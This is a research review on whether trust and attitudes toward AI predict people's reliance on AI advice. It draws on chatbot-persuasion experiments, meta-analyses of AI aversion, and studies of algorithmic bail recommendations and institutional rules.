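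The chatbot's record made no such difference when participants received no feedback. They followed the consistently wrong chatbot 48 per cent of the time and the consistently right one 38 per cent. People can therefore have a lot of experience with an AI without learning how far to trust it. Experience can still change their attitudes. Colombatto and colleagues found that people who had seen AI advice for planning events became more confident in AI, although nobody had told them whether the advice was good.

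A relationship can also appear because researchers measured both the attitude and the supposed behaviour with rating scales, since some people choose high numbers whatever the question and others like to seem consistent. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, general trust in AI predicted how much people said they intended to rely on financial advice, but nobody invested any money. Pal and colleagues' correlation of 0.69 between attitude to algorithms and intention to follow one has the same weakness. *Trustworthy FinAInce* recommends that researchers also record whether people accept, reject or check advice.

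People's reports of their past behaviour can be inaccurate too. In the experiment with faces, people who said they had not used the guidance agreed with it on 43.5 of the 80 faces. Because half of the guidance was wrong, someone who ignored it would agree with it on about 40, however good they were at the task. These people seem to have followed it slightly more than they realised. Those who said they had "always used" it to help them decide agreed with it on only 49.7 faces, though some may have meant that they always considered it without always following it.

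Other problems make relationships look weaker than they are. If a behavioural score comes from a few decisions, luck affects it heavily, and it may be a poor guide to how the same person would behave next time. Researchers call the consistency of a score its reliability. It normally ranges from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise), and it limits the correlation they can expect to see:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the behavioural score)

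In the study of ChatGPT labels, the trust questionnaire had a reliability of 0.87, but the difference in acceptance between the two labels had a reliability of only 0.106. Together, these reliabilities would shrink a correlation to about 30% of its true size (the square root of 0.87 × 0.106), so even a strong true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.15. With 103 participants, the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a correlation that small. Fabio and colleagues rightly say that their results don't show that trust and attitudes are unrelated to the effect of the label.

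Small studies can miss real correlations or overestimate them. With 103 people and a perfectly reliable score, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.27, which is larger than most in this field. For a correlation of 0.1, the same chance requires about 780 people. In the health study, the confidence interval for general trust in technology extends up to 0.23, so it includes the correlations of 0.16 to 0.18 between trust and choices about navigation, mortgages and trials in the Italian survey. Small studies that do find a significant relationship tend to overestimate it, because only large estimates reach significance.

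These problems suggest that the highest correlations are too high, probably including the 0.425 that Warren and colleagues found between trust and use of an AI fact-checker. They also suggest that correlations near zero, such as the 0.01 in the study of ChatGPT labels, are little evidence for or against a link between questionnaire answers and behavior.

### A study that could settle the dispute

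A better study would measure attitudes well before the behaviour they are supposed to predict. In a first session, about 1,000 people could complete questionnaires on trust in technology, attitudes to AI and need for cognition. They could then try several AI systems on different tasks, such as estimating prices, checking claims and reading medical images, and rate their trust in each. The researchers would randomly set each system's accuracy in this session, to separate the effect of experience from people's existing attitudes.

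Three or four weeks later, participants would return, answer a new set of questions alone, and rate their confidence in each answer. The researchers would then show them advice that disagreed with about 40 of their answers. The advice would sometimes be right and sometimes wrong. Participants would earn a meaningful bonus for accuracy. Some participants would see the same advice labelled as a human expert's, because people who take everyone's advice would otherwise look as if they especially trusted AI.

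The measured correlation between questionnaire answers and behavior depends heavily on how many decisions each person makes. Suppose a single decision has a reliability of 0.1 as a measure of a person's general readiness to follow AI. Even with a perfect questionnaire, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.09 if each person made one decision. If each person made 40 decisions, the reliability of their average would rise to about 0.82, and the correlation would appear as about 0.27.

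The results would help to separate the competing views:

| View | What the study should find |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires say little about behaviour | Earlier answers add almost nothing once researchers know how confident people were and how far the advice was from their first answer |
| Specific trust predicts specific acts | Trust in each system predicts reliance on that system weeks later, and general trust adds little |
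| People have a general readiness to trust machines | General trust predicts average reliance across all the systems, including among people with the same early experience |

Because some of the advice would be wrong, the study would also show which attitudes predict appropriate reliance and which predict only deference.

Researchers could also repeat the trust ratings and the decisions several months later. They could compare people who had relied on AI equally at first, and see whether those who had trusted it more came to rely on it more. They could also compare people who had started with equal trust, and see whether those who had relied on AI more came to trust it more. Both could happen, since someone who trusts an AI is more likely to try it, and someone who tries it and gets good answers has a reason to trust it.

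## How much depends on the person and how much on the situation

An attitude can reliably predict behaviour but still matter little compared with the circumstances in which people receive advice. According to the situational view, whether people defer or resist depends mainly on the task, the adviser's past performance and whether they find out who was right. For example, the same person may follow an AI's directions across town but ignore its advice about a divorce. If this view is right, the decision people face should predict their behaviour better than their answers to a questionnaire.

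### The case for the situation

The most direct evidence that the situation matters comes from people who respond differently to AI on different tasks. In one study, by Kornowicz and Thommes, participants followed a model's advice more often on questions about heart disease than on questions about football. The same people answered both sets of questions, so the difference can't be due to some participants trusting AI more than others.

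The difficulty of the task also affects how much people rely on advice. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, had 1,500 people estimate how many people were in a photograph, see advice and estimate again. The advice was supposedly either the estimate of an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first of three experiments, participants gave advice about 0.15 more weight when the photograph was hard, and about 0.11 more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm. In all three, the extra weight given to the algorithm was about 0.04 larger on hard photographs. Participants who were good at the task favoured the algorithm as much as those who were bad at it.

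People also turn to AI more often when a task is harder. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, participants used a chatbot for 57 per cent of harder tasks, such as naming five Olympic medallists, and 38 per cent of easier ones, such as naming one.

The adviser's record has a large effect on trust. In an experiment reported in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people who worked with more reliable automation trusted it more, by over one standard deviation. Their behaviour may have changed less, since Patton and Wickens found that reliability raises trust about twice as fast as it raises use. But *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* found that only signs of the adviser's quality, and not characteristics of the task, independently predicted how much weight people gave advice.

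Presentation can matter as well. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time, which varied how finely the AI's advice was broken down and whether it came with a written explanation. These changes affected how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told its good advice from its bad advice. Trust similarly goes with following both right and wrong advice. But in an experiment by Landes and colleagues, described in *Tailored to you* (2026), people seldom adopted moral advice that the AI justified badly.

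Some features of a situation make no detectable difference. In its flood-barrier experiment, *Personalized to Persuade* varied how warm the assistant was and how closely it tailored its arguments to the participant, but people changed sides about equally often whichever version they talked to. Self-rated familiarity with AI did predict who sided with the assistant. Whether the person or the situation matters more therefore depends on which attitudes and which features of the situation researchers compare.

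### Perceived ability and the need for personal treatment

The largest review of when people prefer AI supports the situational view, with some qualifications. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposed that people prefer AI to humans only when they think both that AI is more capable and that the decision doesn't call for treating someone as an individual.

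Cohen's d measures preference here as the difference between reactions to AI and to humans, in standard deviations. People preferred AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans otherwise (d = −0.50). If different people rate the AI and the human, a randomly chosen rating of the AI will be higher than one of the human about 58 per cent of the time when d is 0.27, and about 36 per cent of the time when d is −0.50.

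The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates the four possible combinations. These figures leave out eight extreme results:

| Do people think AI is more capable? | Do they think personal treatment is necessary? | Average d | Range expected for 80% of new studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
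| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The ranges are so wide that, even when both conditions favour AI, about one new study in five should find that people prefer humans. Other factors must therefore matter a good deal, perhaps including who took part.

Both conditions are also perceptions, so people can differ on them. Two patients with the same suspicious mole may disagree about whether an AI recognises cancer better than a dermatologist, and about whether their own case is unusual. The belief about who is better is central to the relative-confidence view, and Longoni and colleagues called the sense of being a special case "uniqueness neglect". Some of what looks like an effect of the situation may therefore come from beliefs about it that most people share.

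Qin and colleagues also had 13 coders rate how much logical reasoning and emotion each decision involved. When they replaced one or both of the original conditions with these ratings, they could no longer predict when people would prefer AI. People evidently don't prefer AI for a decision just because it calls for analysis.

The meta-analysis can't show how much individual differences in these beliefs matter, because it compares groups of results. To find out, researchers would have to ask many people about the same decision and check whether those who think AI is more capable are more likely to choose it.

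Another meta-analysis, summarised by the American Marketing Association in *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, suggests that people's role matters. People generally preferred human advice to AI advice when they had to decide whether to accept a recommendation, but showed no significant preference when they judged what humans and AI had produced without having to act on it. The preference for human advice was also weaker when the decision felt remote, for example because it had little to do with them personally.

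This is a reason not to rely on ratings of AI advice to predict who will take it. Qin and colleagues similarly found that appreciation of AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. But the two roles may differ in more than responsibility, since a bystander rating a well-written health plan judges the text, while a patient who accepts one also judges its source. And the preference for human advice is only an average. In the investment experiments in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, people with real money at stake followed ChatGPT more often than they followed a professional.

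### Feedback and the adviser's record

Jones and colleagues provide the best evidence on feedback, because they controlled both the adviser's record and whether people learned about it. Participants answered 30 questions, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's first answer.

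The table shows how often participants adopted the chatbot's answer in that last conversation. In the first two rows, researchers picked a question the participant was unsure about, and the chatbot was right about half the time. In the last two, they picked the question the participant was most sure of and had answered correctly, so the chatbot was always wrong:

| First answer | Told the correct answers? | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
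|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

The chatbot's record made no significant difference to how much people relied on it unless they received feedback. With feedback, they relied much less on a chatbot that had always been wrong, but 61 per cent of those who were unsure still adopted its answer.

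Feedback could also make bad advice more persuasive, by showing people that the chatbot had been reliable. Among those who had been sure of a correct answer, 67 per cent gave it up if they had learned that the chatbot had been right four times, compared with 38 per cent of those who had talked to an equally accurate chatbot without feedback.

In a fourth experiment, some participants talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant, and all received feedback. They ended up agreeing with the AI 83 per cent of the time and with the human 65 per cent. The AI's arguments probably explain more of this difference than trust in AI does. The researchers called both "an advisor", though 94 per cent of those who talked to the AI recognised it. But the AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans' and used far more mathematics. A good record helped the AI more than it helped human advisers.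 In the last conversation, people adopted the AI's answer 90 per cent of the time if it had always been right and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent.

Feedback may help people resist wrong AI advice more than higher stakes do. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points when the stakes were low and 16 when they were high, a difference that could easily be chance. Shaw and Nave found that people rejected more wrong answers when they received both payment and feedback, and the feedback may account for most of that effect.

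### Average effects and correlations

An average effect measures how much a group's behaviour changes between two situations, while a correlation measures whether people who differ in some attitude also behave differently, usually within one situation. So these large effects don't show that the situation matters more than attitudes, even though the correlations for attitudes are small. Feedback could make everyone 30 percentage points less likely to follow an AI without changing who follows it most, and trust would then still predict who does. A situation can also change people's behaviour without having an average effect, if it makes half of them more willing to follow AI and the other half less willing by the same amount.

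Jones and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of person and situation. People one standard deviation higher in need for cognition were 3.9 percentage points less likely to adopt the chatbot's answer. Of the ten traits tested, only this one had a relationship that survived correction for multiple tests, and only on one of the two outcomes. Self-rated knowledge of the subject did not predict resistance. When people received feedback about the chatbot's record, that record made a difference of 46 points (67 against 21 per cent). When a sample is split evenly between two groups, one standard deviation is half the distance between them, so the comparable figure for the record is 23 points, about six times as large as for need for cognition.

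However, that ratio overstates how much the situation matters. The researchers compared the most extreme track records possible, always right and always wrong, while the participants were students at one university, who probably differ less than people in general. The researchers also measured need for cognition with only three statements, and a short, noisy scale makes a relationship look weaker. The person might well matter more than the situation in a study that compared a chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time with one that is right 95 per cent of the time, and whose participants ranged from engineers to people who had never used AI.

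*Trust in automation*, a review of 127 studies up to 2013, concluded that disposition, situation and experience with a system all contribute to trust. It may be more useful to ask when each factor matters than how much it contributes overall.

### When attitudes might matter most

Attitudes might predict behaviour best when people get no feedback and are unsure of the answer themselves, because they then have little to go on except their general view of machines. If they learn after every answer that an AI was wrong, they have a good reason to stop following it, whatever they thought of AI beforehand. When the effect of an attitude depends on the situation in this way, statisticians call it an interaction.

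Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose 400 people receive wrong advice from an AI. Half have high trust in AI and half low, and half of each group have received feedback on the AI's earlier answers:

| Invented data | High trust, followed wrong advice | Low trust, followed wrong advice | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 25% | 20% | 5 points | 0.06 |
| No feedback | 65% | 35% | 30 points | 0.30 |

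A researcher who gave everyone feedback would find a correlation of 0.06 and might conclude that trust hardly matters, while one who gave nobody feedback would find 0.30 and might call trust an important predictor. Pooling their data would give 0.18, which is too high for people who get feedback and too low for those who don't.

In the pooled data, feedback accounts for about 8 per cent of the variance in behaviour, trust for 3 per cent and the interaction for less than 2 per cent. Trust makes six times as much difference without feedback as with it, even though the interaction seems negligible as a share of variance. These shares would change if the feedback were vaguer or the participants more alike, so the percentage of deference due to the person is not fixed.

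Data from Jones and colleagues give one reason to doubt the prediction. Among participants who were unsure and received no feedback, about 89 per cent adopted the chatbot's answer, so attitudes could have made only a limited difference. Even if everyone who resisted came from the less trusting half of this group, 78 per cent of that half would still have adopted the answer, compared with 100 per cent of the other half, a gap of 22 points. Among participants who were sure of their answer and received no feedback, about 44 per cent adopted the chatbot's, so the two halves could in principle have differed by as much as 88 points. Attitudes may therefore matter most when people have reasons both to follow the AI and to resist it, and less when they have no idea of the answer.

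No study seems to have tested directly whether feedback changes how well attitudes predict reliance on AI advice. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues measured need for cognition and randomly assigned feedback, but they do not report whether the two interacted. About 200 people in that experiment talked with the chatbot, which would give a researcher only about an even chance of detecting the interaction in the invented example. An 80 per cent chance would require about 400 people, and a weaker interaction would require many more.

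In Tully and colleagues' last study, people who knew more about AI preferred it less for tasks that seem to need human qualities, but more for mechanical ones. By contrast, Shaw and Nave's time limit did not detectably change how people's characteristics related to following the assistant.

Jones and colleagues found that the effect of confidence on persuasion depended on whether people's first answer was right. Among people who were 50 per cent confident, the chatbot persuaded about 82 per cent of those whose first answer was correct and 83 per cent of those whose answer was wrong. Among people who were 90 per cent confident, it persuaded 60 per cent and 77 per cent respectively. Confidence made people harder to persuade mainly when their first answer was correct, which suggests that they resisted because they knew something and not just because they were stubborn. This difference appeared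 only in conversations. When the chatbot merely stated an answer, confident people were as likely to accept a false one as a true one.

### Advisers that are usually right

Much of this evidence comes from studies of advisers unlike current AI models. The studies in Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis date from 2000 to 2022. Their framework predicts that people will prefer AI more often if they now think it is more capable than humans at more tasks. Whether someone believes AI is capable might then matter less, because most people would believe it, and how much they want personal treatment might matter more. The belief that AI can't treat people as individuals may also be changing as companies personalise their chatbots.

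*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports a pension experiment from spring 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were among the best models. Most participants changed their investments in the direction the AI recommended, but they still gave considerable weight to their own first choice and often made further changes that the AI had not suggested. People might follow a stronger model more closely, but this experiment was too early to test newer models.

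The AI's error rate matters as well as the date, because frequent errors make any trait that leads people to avoid AI seem useful. Rare errors also make feedback less informative. Someone who checks four answers has a 94 per cent chance of finding a mistake if the adviser is wrong half the time, but a 19 per cent chance if it is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Users of a very accurate model may go a long time without a reason to doubt it, and need for cognition or trust may affect whether they catch its occasional mistakes. This is a guess, because experiments with advisers that are wrong half the time don't test it.

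A good test would give people real models of different quality and see whether the same attitudes predict reliance on each. The experiments from 2026 come close but don't do this. Jones and colleagues varied accuracy by instructing a chatbot to argue for false answers, which may sound different from an unintended mistake. They also used GPT-4.5 in three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, with different participants and questions, so comparing the models would mean little. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* kept the AI's accuracy at 75 per cent throughout.

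Studies that follow people over time are also scarce. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure reliance and trust immediately after people have used an AI. One exception it describes is a study by Kahr and colleagues, which found that logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time although they knew it was imperfect. In Jones and colleagues' five short conversations, by contrast, reliance was high from the start and fell mainly when people learned that the chatbot had been wrong. Professionals may be warier than students at first, or months of use may build a kind of trust that can't develop in five conversations.

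Using AI can also make people more likely to use it again. *The efficiency-gain illusion* randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI for later tasks. Those who had used AI chose it for 44.5 per cent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 per cent for those who had worked alone. AI use that someone did not choose can therefore become a habit, which a later questionnaire might record as a favourable attitude to AI.

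Longer experience does not seem to make people treat all uses of AI alike. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that participants, surveyed three times, shifted towards relying on AI. In the last survey, 69.6 per cent said that using AI to solve problems at work was not cheating, and the same percentage said that using it in academic assessments was cheating. If the same people answered both questions, at least 39 per cent of them held both views.

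## Individual attitudes and the power of algorithms in institutions

In most experiments on AI advice, participants can ignore the AI and lose at most a small bonus. People at work often have more to lose. Suppose a council buys software that scores benefit claims for the risk of fraud. The software fills in "suspend payment" on every high-scoring claim. A clerk has six minutes for each claim, and one who disagrees with the software has to write a justification and get a manager to sign it. If the clerk pays a fraudulent claim, an auditor will ask why they ignored the score, but nobody will question them for suspending an honest claimant's payment. Most clerks will probably suspend most high-scoring claims, even if they think the software is poor.

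Macro-level accounts explain such outcomes through institutions, rules and social structure. On this view, purchasing contracts, default settings, workloads and liability give an algorithm its power, whatever the staff think of it. Micro-level accounts use individual characteristics, such as trust in automation, to explain what people do.

Milella and Cabitza use the term "algority" for an individual tendency, but their paper begins with a television sketch that fits the macro-level view better. A hospital clerk proposes a joint replacement for a child who has come for a routine procedure. When the mother protests, the clerk replies, "the computer says no." The clerk may have no opinion of the computer, but the hospital has let its output settle the question.

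### Theories of algorithmic power

The main theories set out to explain different things, and they disagree about whether an algorithm's power depends on what people believe.

The writer Clay Shirky used the term "algorithmic authority" in 2009 to explain why people rely on sources such as Google's search results and Wikipedia. In the excerpts in P2P Foundation's *The emergence of algorithmic authority*, he describes people treating a process as authoritative even though no particular person vouches for the result. Another passage, quoted in *Legal and Algorithmic Authority*, adds that an authoritative source is one that people in the same group trust together, and compares relying on it to due diligence. An employee who gets a wrong answer from a source that all their colleagues use can say that anyone would have done the same, so they may use it even if they privately doubt it.

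Lustig and Nardi (2015), in *Algorithmic Authority*, broadened the term to include the power to direct what people do. They follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining authority as power that people regard as legitimate. They surveyed 510 Bitcoin users and interviewed 22. Users preferred the currency's code to banks and governments, which they considered untrustworthy, but still thought the system needed human judgement. Some said they would switch to another digital currency if Bitcoin became centralised. This kind of authority depends on attitudes, but the users had chosen Bitcoin and could leave it, whereas a benefit claimant can't choose another council's software.

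The sociologist A. Aneesh used "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure what people can do, as prices do in a market and regulations do in a bureaucracy. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) applies the word to government systems in which algorithms gather and organise the information behind decisions, even if officials still make them.

Danaher's argument is about legitimacy, or what gives a public body the right to impose its decisions. If an algorithm finds tax evaders more accurately than inspectors do, anyone who judges a procedure only by its results has a reason to let the algorithm choose whom to investigate. But if nobody can understand why it chose a particular taxpayer, neither the taxpayer nor the inspector can properly question the choice. The more accurate such algorithms become, the stronger the case for procedures that ordinary people can't understand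 or take part in. Danaher doubts that societies can avoid this without giving up much of what they value about the decisions. Public trust would not solve the problem, because taxpayers who trusted the algorithm still wouldn't understand its choices.

Airoldi (2023), in *Computational Authority in Platform Society*, separates power that depends on people recognising it from power that does not. A surgeon who decides to operate because an AI suggests it recognises what Airoldi calls computational authority. A bank's system that rejects a loan application exercises "opaque coercion", which works whether or not the applicant believes in it or knows about it. Many cases fall in between. Someone buying a plane ticket can't change the price an algorithm sets, but can try another website if the price seems unfair.

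Airoldi also describes slower effects on whole societies. Models trained on biased police reports can reproduce the bias in later policing, and students may learn to write with plagiarism-detection software in mind. Trust questionnaires are poorly suited to detecting either effect.

Beer (2017) argues in *The Social Power of Algorithms* that the idea of an algorithm has power, as well as the algorithm itself. People describe algorithms as neutral, efficient and objective, and organisations can use this reputation to justify introducing them. On this account, beliefs about algorithms help determine whether an office adopts the software, before any clerk sees its output.

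Attitudes therefore matter in some macro-level theories. Algorithmic authority and computational authority both require people to accept the algorithm as a legitimate guide, though they need not judge it for themselves. Algocracy and opaque coercion can exist even if everyone affected objects.

### What each level can explain

| | Micro-level accounts | Macro-level accounts |
|---|---|---|
| What they explain | Why one person accepts an output that another rejects | Why an institution acts on outputs at all, and who bears the consequences |
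| What researchers observe | People and their individual decisions | Offices, courts, laws and populations |
| Usual evidence | Questionnaires and experiments | Policy changes, official records, fieldwork and social theory |
| Remedies | Training, feedback and choice of staff | New override rules, liability, contracts and rights of appeal |

The choice between an individual and an institutional explanation matters most for the remedy. If clerks suspend honest claimants because they overrate the software, showing them its mistakes might help. If they already know about the mistakes but have six minutes per claim and fear the auditor, training will mostly make them unhappier about what they do. The council would have to give them more time or stop penalising reasonable overrides.

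### An office where trust makes no difference

People's behaviour can differ greatly from their attitudes, as an invented example shows. Two offices use the same software, and each employs 100 clerks who trust it and 100 who don't. Clerks in one office must write out their reasons whenever they override an output, while clerks in the other can override it with one click.

| Invented data | High-trust clerks accept | Low-trust clerks accept | All clerks accept | Correlation between trust and accepting |
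|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.00 |
| One click | 90% | 70% | 80% | 0.25 |

Writing reasons takes so long that clerks do it only for blatant errors, such as a claim that the software has matched to the wrong person. These errors make up 5 per cent of outputs, and both groups of clerks spot them. The low-trust clerks doubt many other outputs but accept them anyway.

The software has considerable power in the office because clerks accept 95 per cent of its outputs, even though a survey that asked for written reasons would find that half of them distrust it. A manager who saw only the acceptance rate might wrongly conclude that the clerks trusted the software.

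Trust predicts acceptance in the one-click office, so the correlation of zero does not show that trust is unimportant in general. When nearly everyone accepts nearly everything, there is little variation in acceptance for attitudes to predict.

Attitudes also help predict whose behaviour the rule changes. If the one-click office started requiring written reasons and its clerks then behaved like those in the other office, acceptance would rise by 5 percentage points among high-trust clerks and 25 points among low-trust clerks.

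### Compliance without influence

Like the dermatologists' agreement with their AI, a high acceptance rate in an office may include many decisions that staff would have made anyway.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested this for bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the defendant on a promise to return to court or to require a cash deposit. A formula uses risk scores, based mainly on the defendant's age and criminal history, to recommend one or the other. The researchers calculated a recommendation for every case but decided at random whether the judge would see it:

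| | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw the recommendation (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1 per cent of the cases in which the judge had not seen it, and in 24.5 per cent of those in which the judge had. The differences in the first group can't be rejections of advice, because the judge had not seen any.

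The judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation about three-quarters of the time when the judge saw it and 69.9 per cent of the time when the judge didn't, so seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The judge required cash in about 25 per cent of cases either way. The recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions detectably more accurate, and following them automatically would have made the decisions worse. The trial studied one judge, so it can't show how judges with different attitudes would have responded.

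Poland's system for profiling unemployed people is a common example of compliance, because job-centre clerks reportedly almost never changed the category that the computer assigned. The clerks may have thought the categories were right, but they may also have lacked the time to change them or feared having to defend a change. We can't infer the reason from the low rate of changes, and we would need a comparison group of clerks who worked unaided to know how many decisions the computer altered.

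### Recommendations and blame

Changes in official rules provide better evidence for the macro-level view. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 criminal cases in Kentucky, where judges made bail decisions over the phone in a few minutes. Judges could already hear an algorithm's rating of the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. Starting in June 2011, a new law recommended release without a cash payment for everyone rated low or moderate. The way the ratings were calculated stayed the same. Judges who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

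Lenient decisions rose by about 50 per cent for low-risk and moderate-risk cases, compared with high-risk cases, which had no recommendation. The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant, so it should have changed nothing if they used the algorithm only as information. Some of the rise may have come from the law also requiring judges to consider the ratings, which had previously been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already used them in about 80 per cent of cases. When this is taken into account, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent among cases near the border between moderate and high risk.

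Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges expected if a release went wrong. In the paper's model, a judge compares two expected costs:

expected cost of leniency = chance of misconduct × blame for the release

expected cost of requiring money = chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost to the judge of jailing someone

In an invented case, the chance of misconduct is 20 per cent and the judge would receive 10 units of blame for it, so leniency has an expected loss of 2. If requiring money would keep the defendant in jail half the time, and the judge would count that as a loss of 3 units, its expected loss is 1.5, so the judge requires money. If an official recommendation then halves the blame, because the judge can point to the legislature, the expected loss from leniency falls to 1 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge's opinions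 of the defendant and the algorithm have not changed.

The Kentucky results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because nobody measured how much blame judges expected. Some judges may instead have seen the law as a statement of what they ought to do, and others may have found it easier not to give a reason. In either case, the rule probably still caused the change, because judges' trust in algorithms is unlikely to have risen suddenly in June 2011, and only for cases with a recommendation.

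Elections seem to affect judges in a similar way. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. A stable attitude to algorithms can't explain this temporary change. A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's recommendation may fear that an opponent will use the decision against them in the campaign.

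These effects are larger than usual. Dyevre's (2026) research review, *Man and machine*, concluded that AI in courts has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Kentucky may differ because the legislature backed a clear recommendation that was much more lenient than existing practice. Most macro-level theorists would not be surprised that the same kind of score has a large effect under one set of rules and little effect under another.

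### How people use their discretion

Defenders of individual-level explanations can reply that rules rarely settle every case, and that people differ in how they use the discretion that remains. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations for any reason. The judges overrode 18 per cent of recommendations overall, including about 12 per cent of those to release a defendant and more than half of those to detain one. A general attitude to algorithms can't explain this difference either, because the same judges received both kinds of recommendation.

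Ten per cent of the judges made more accurate decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 90 per cent did worse. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same overall release rate, so judges did not score badly just for being more lenient or stricter.

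The more skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and in similar cases. They had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, though the more skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The most important difference between them was how well they used information that the algorithm didn't have, which a study that only counted overrides would have missed.

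Angelova and colleagues also asked the judges what they considered when requiring money for release. The less skilled judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the more skilled judges to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the less skilled judges became more likely to detain unrelated low-risk defendants. The survey questions were about bail, not trust in algorithms, but the answers link individual officials' views to how well they use their discretion.

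Rules may still limit how often officials use it. In the same city, pretrial officers could recommend overriding the algorithm only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8 per cent of cases, less than half the judges' rate, which fits the macro-level view. But the officers only advised the judges and may have looked for different things, so the approval rule might not explain the lower rate.

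Officials may also follow an algorithm mainly when it agrees with them. In *'Just like I thought'*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not increase their trust. Officers who use a system this way can correct some of its errors, but they are also likely to reject fair recommendations that conflict with their prejudices.

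Prejudice can have the same effect on how people use advice from algorithms and from human experts. In one experiment, people judged teachers after seeing a prediction of their performance. They were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. A later version of the experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, an institutional failure changed how officials used advice by changing their attitudes.

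Few field studies both measure officials' attitudes to algorithms and vary the rules they work under. An office could do both by asking clerks how much they trust its software and, some weeks later, requiring a randomly chosen half to give written reasons for overriding it. It should also hide the software's output in some cases to see what clerks decide without it. If the rule matters more than trust, it should change decisions by more than the difference in decisions between clerks who trust the software and clerks who don't. If the invented example is realistic, that difference should also be smaller among clerks who have to give reasons.

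### Whose attitudes shape the rules?

Individual attitudes may also affect an institution through the people who design its rules. Kentucky's algorithm gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, and lawmakers recommended leniency for anyone with fewer than 14. This covered 90 per cent of cases, although judges had been lenient in only 32 per cent. To keep leniency at its existing level, Albright calculates, lawmakers would have had to set the limit at 4 points. The algorithm ranked defendants by risk, but lawmakers decided how much risk the state should accept, so some of the algorithm's apparent power over judges came from the legislature.

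The same may be true of public opinion. Haesevoets and colleagues found that people in the UK wanted AI to advise the government but not to decide. If politicians respond to views like these, public attitudes could influence whether an agency buys a system and whether an official must review its decisions. Beer's argument suggests that a public that thinks of algorithms as objective will probably object less when an agency introduces one.

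Most attitude research, however, tests a different claim. A correlation between trust and following advice in an experiment does not show that governments automate more when voters trust AI. To test that, researchers would have to compare places or periods in which public attitudes differ, and check whether the attitudes changed before the policies did. Officials may buy software to save money or because a neighbouring council has it, with little regard for what residents think.

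### People with no advice to accept or refuse

Many of the people whom algorithms affect most receive decisions from them rather than advice. For example, a bank's system may reject a loan application before any employee sees it. The usual measures of deference and resistance don't apply to the applicant, who has no advice to follow or resist. The applicant may also never learn that an algorithm was involved, in which case their trust or distrust of algorithms won't affect how they respond.

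Even when an official makes the decision, the person affected may have no influence over how the official uses the algorithm. The Dane County trial relied on defendants not knowing whether the judge had seen a recommendation. Survey respondents can say whether they would prefer an AI or a committee to assess their mortgage, but real applicants seldom have that choice.

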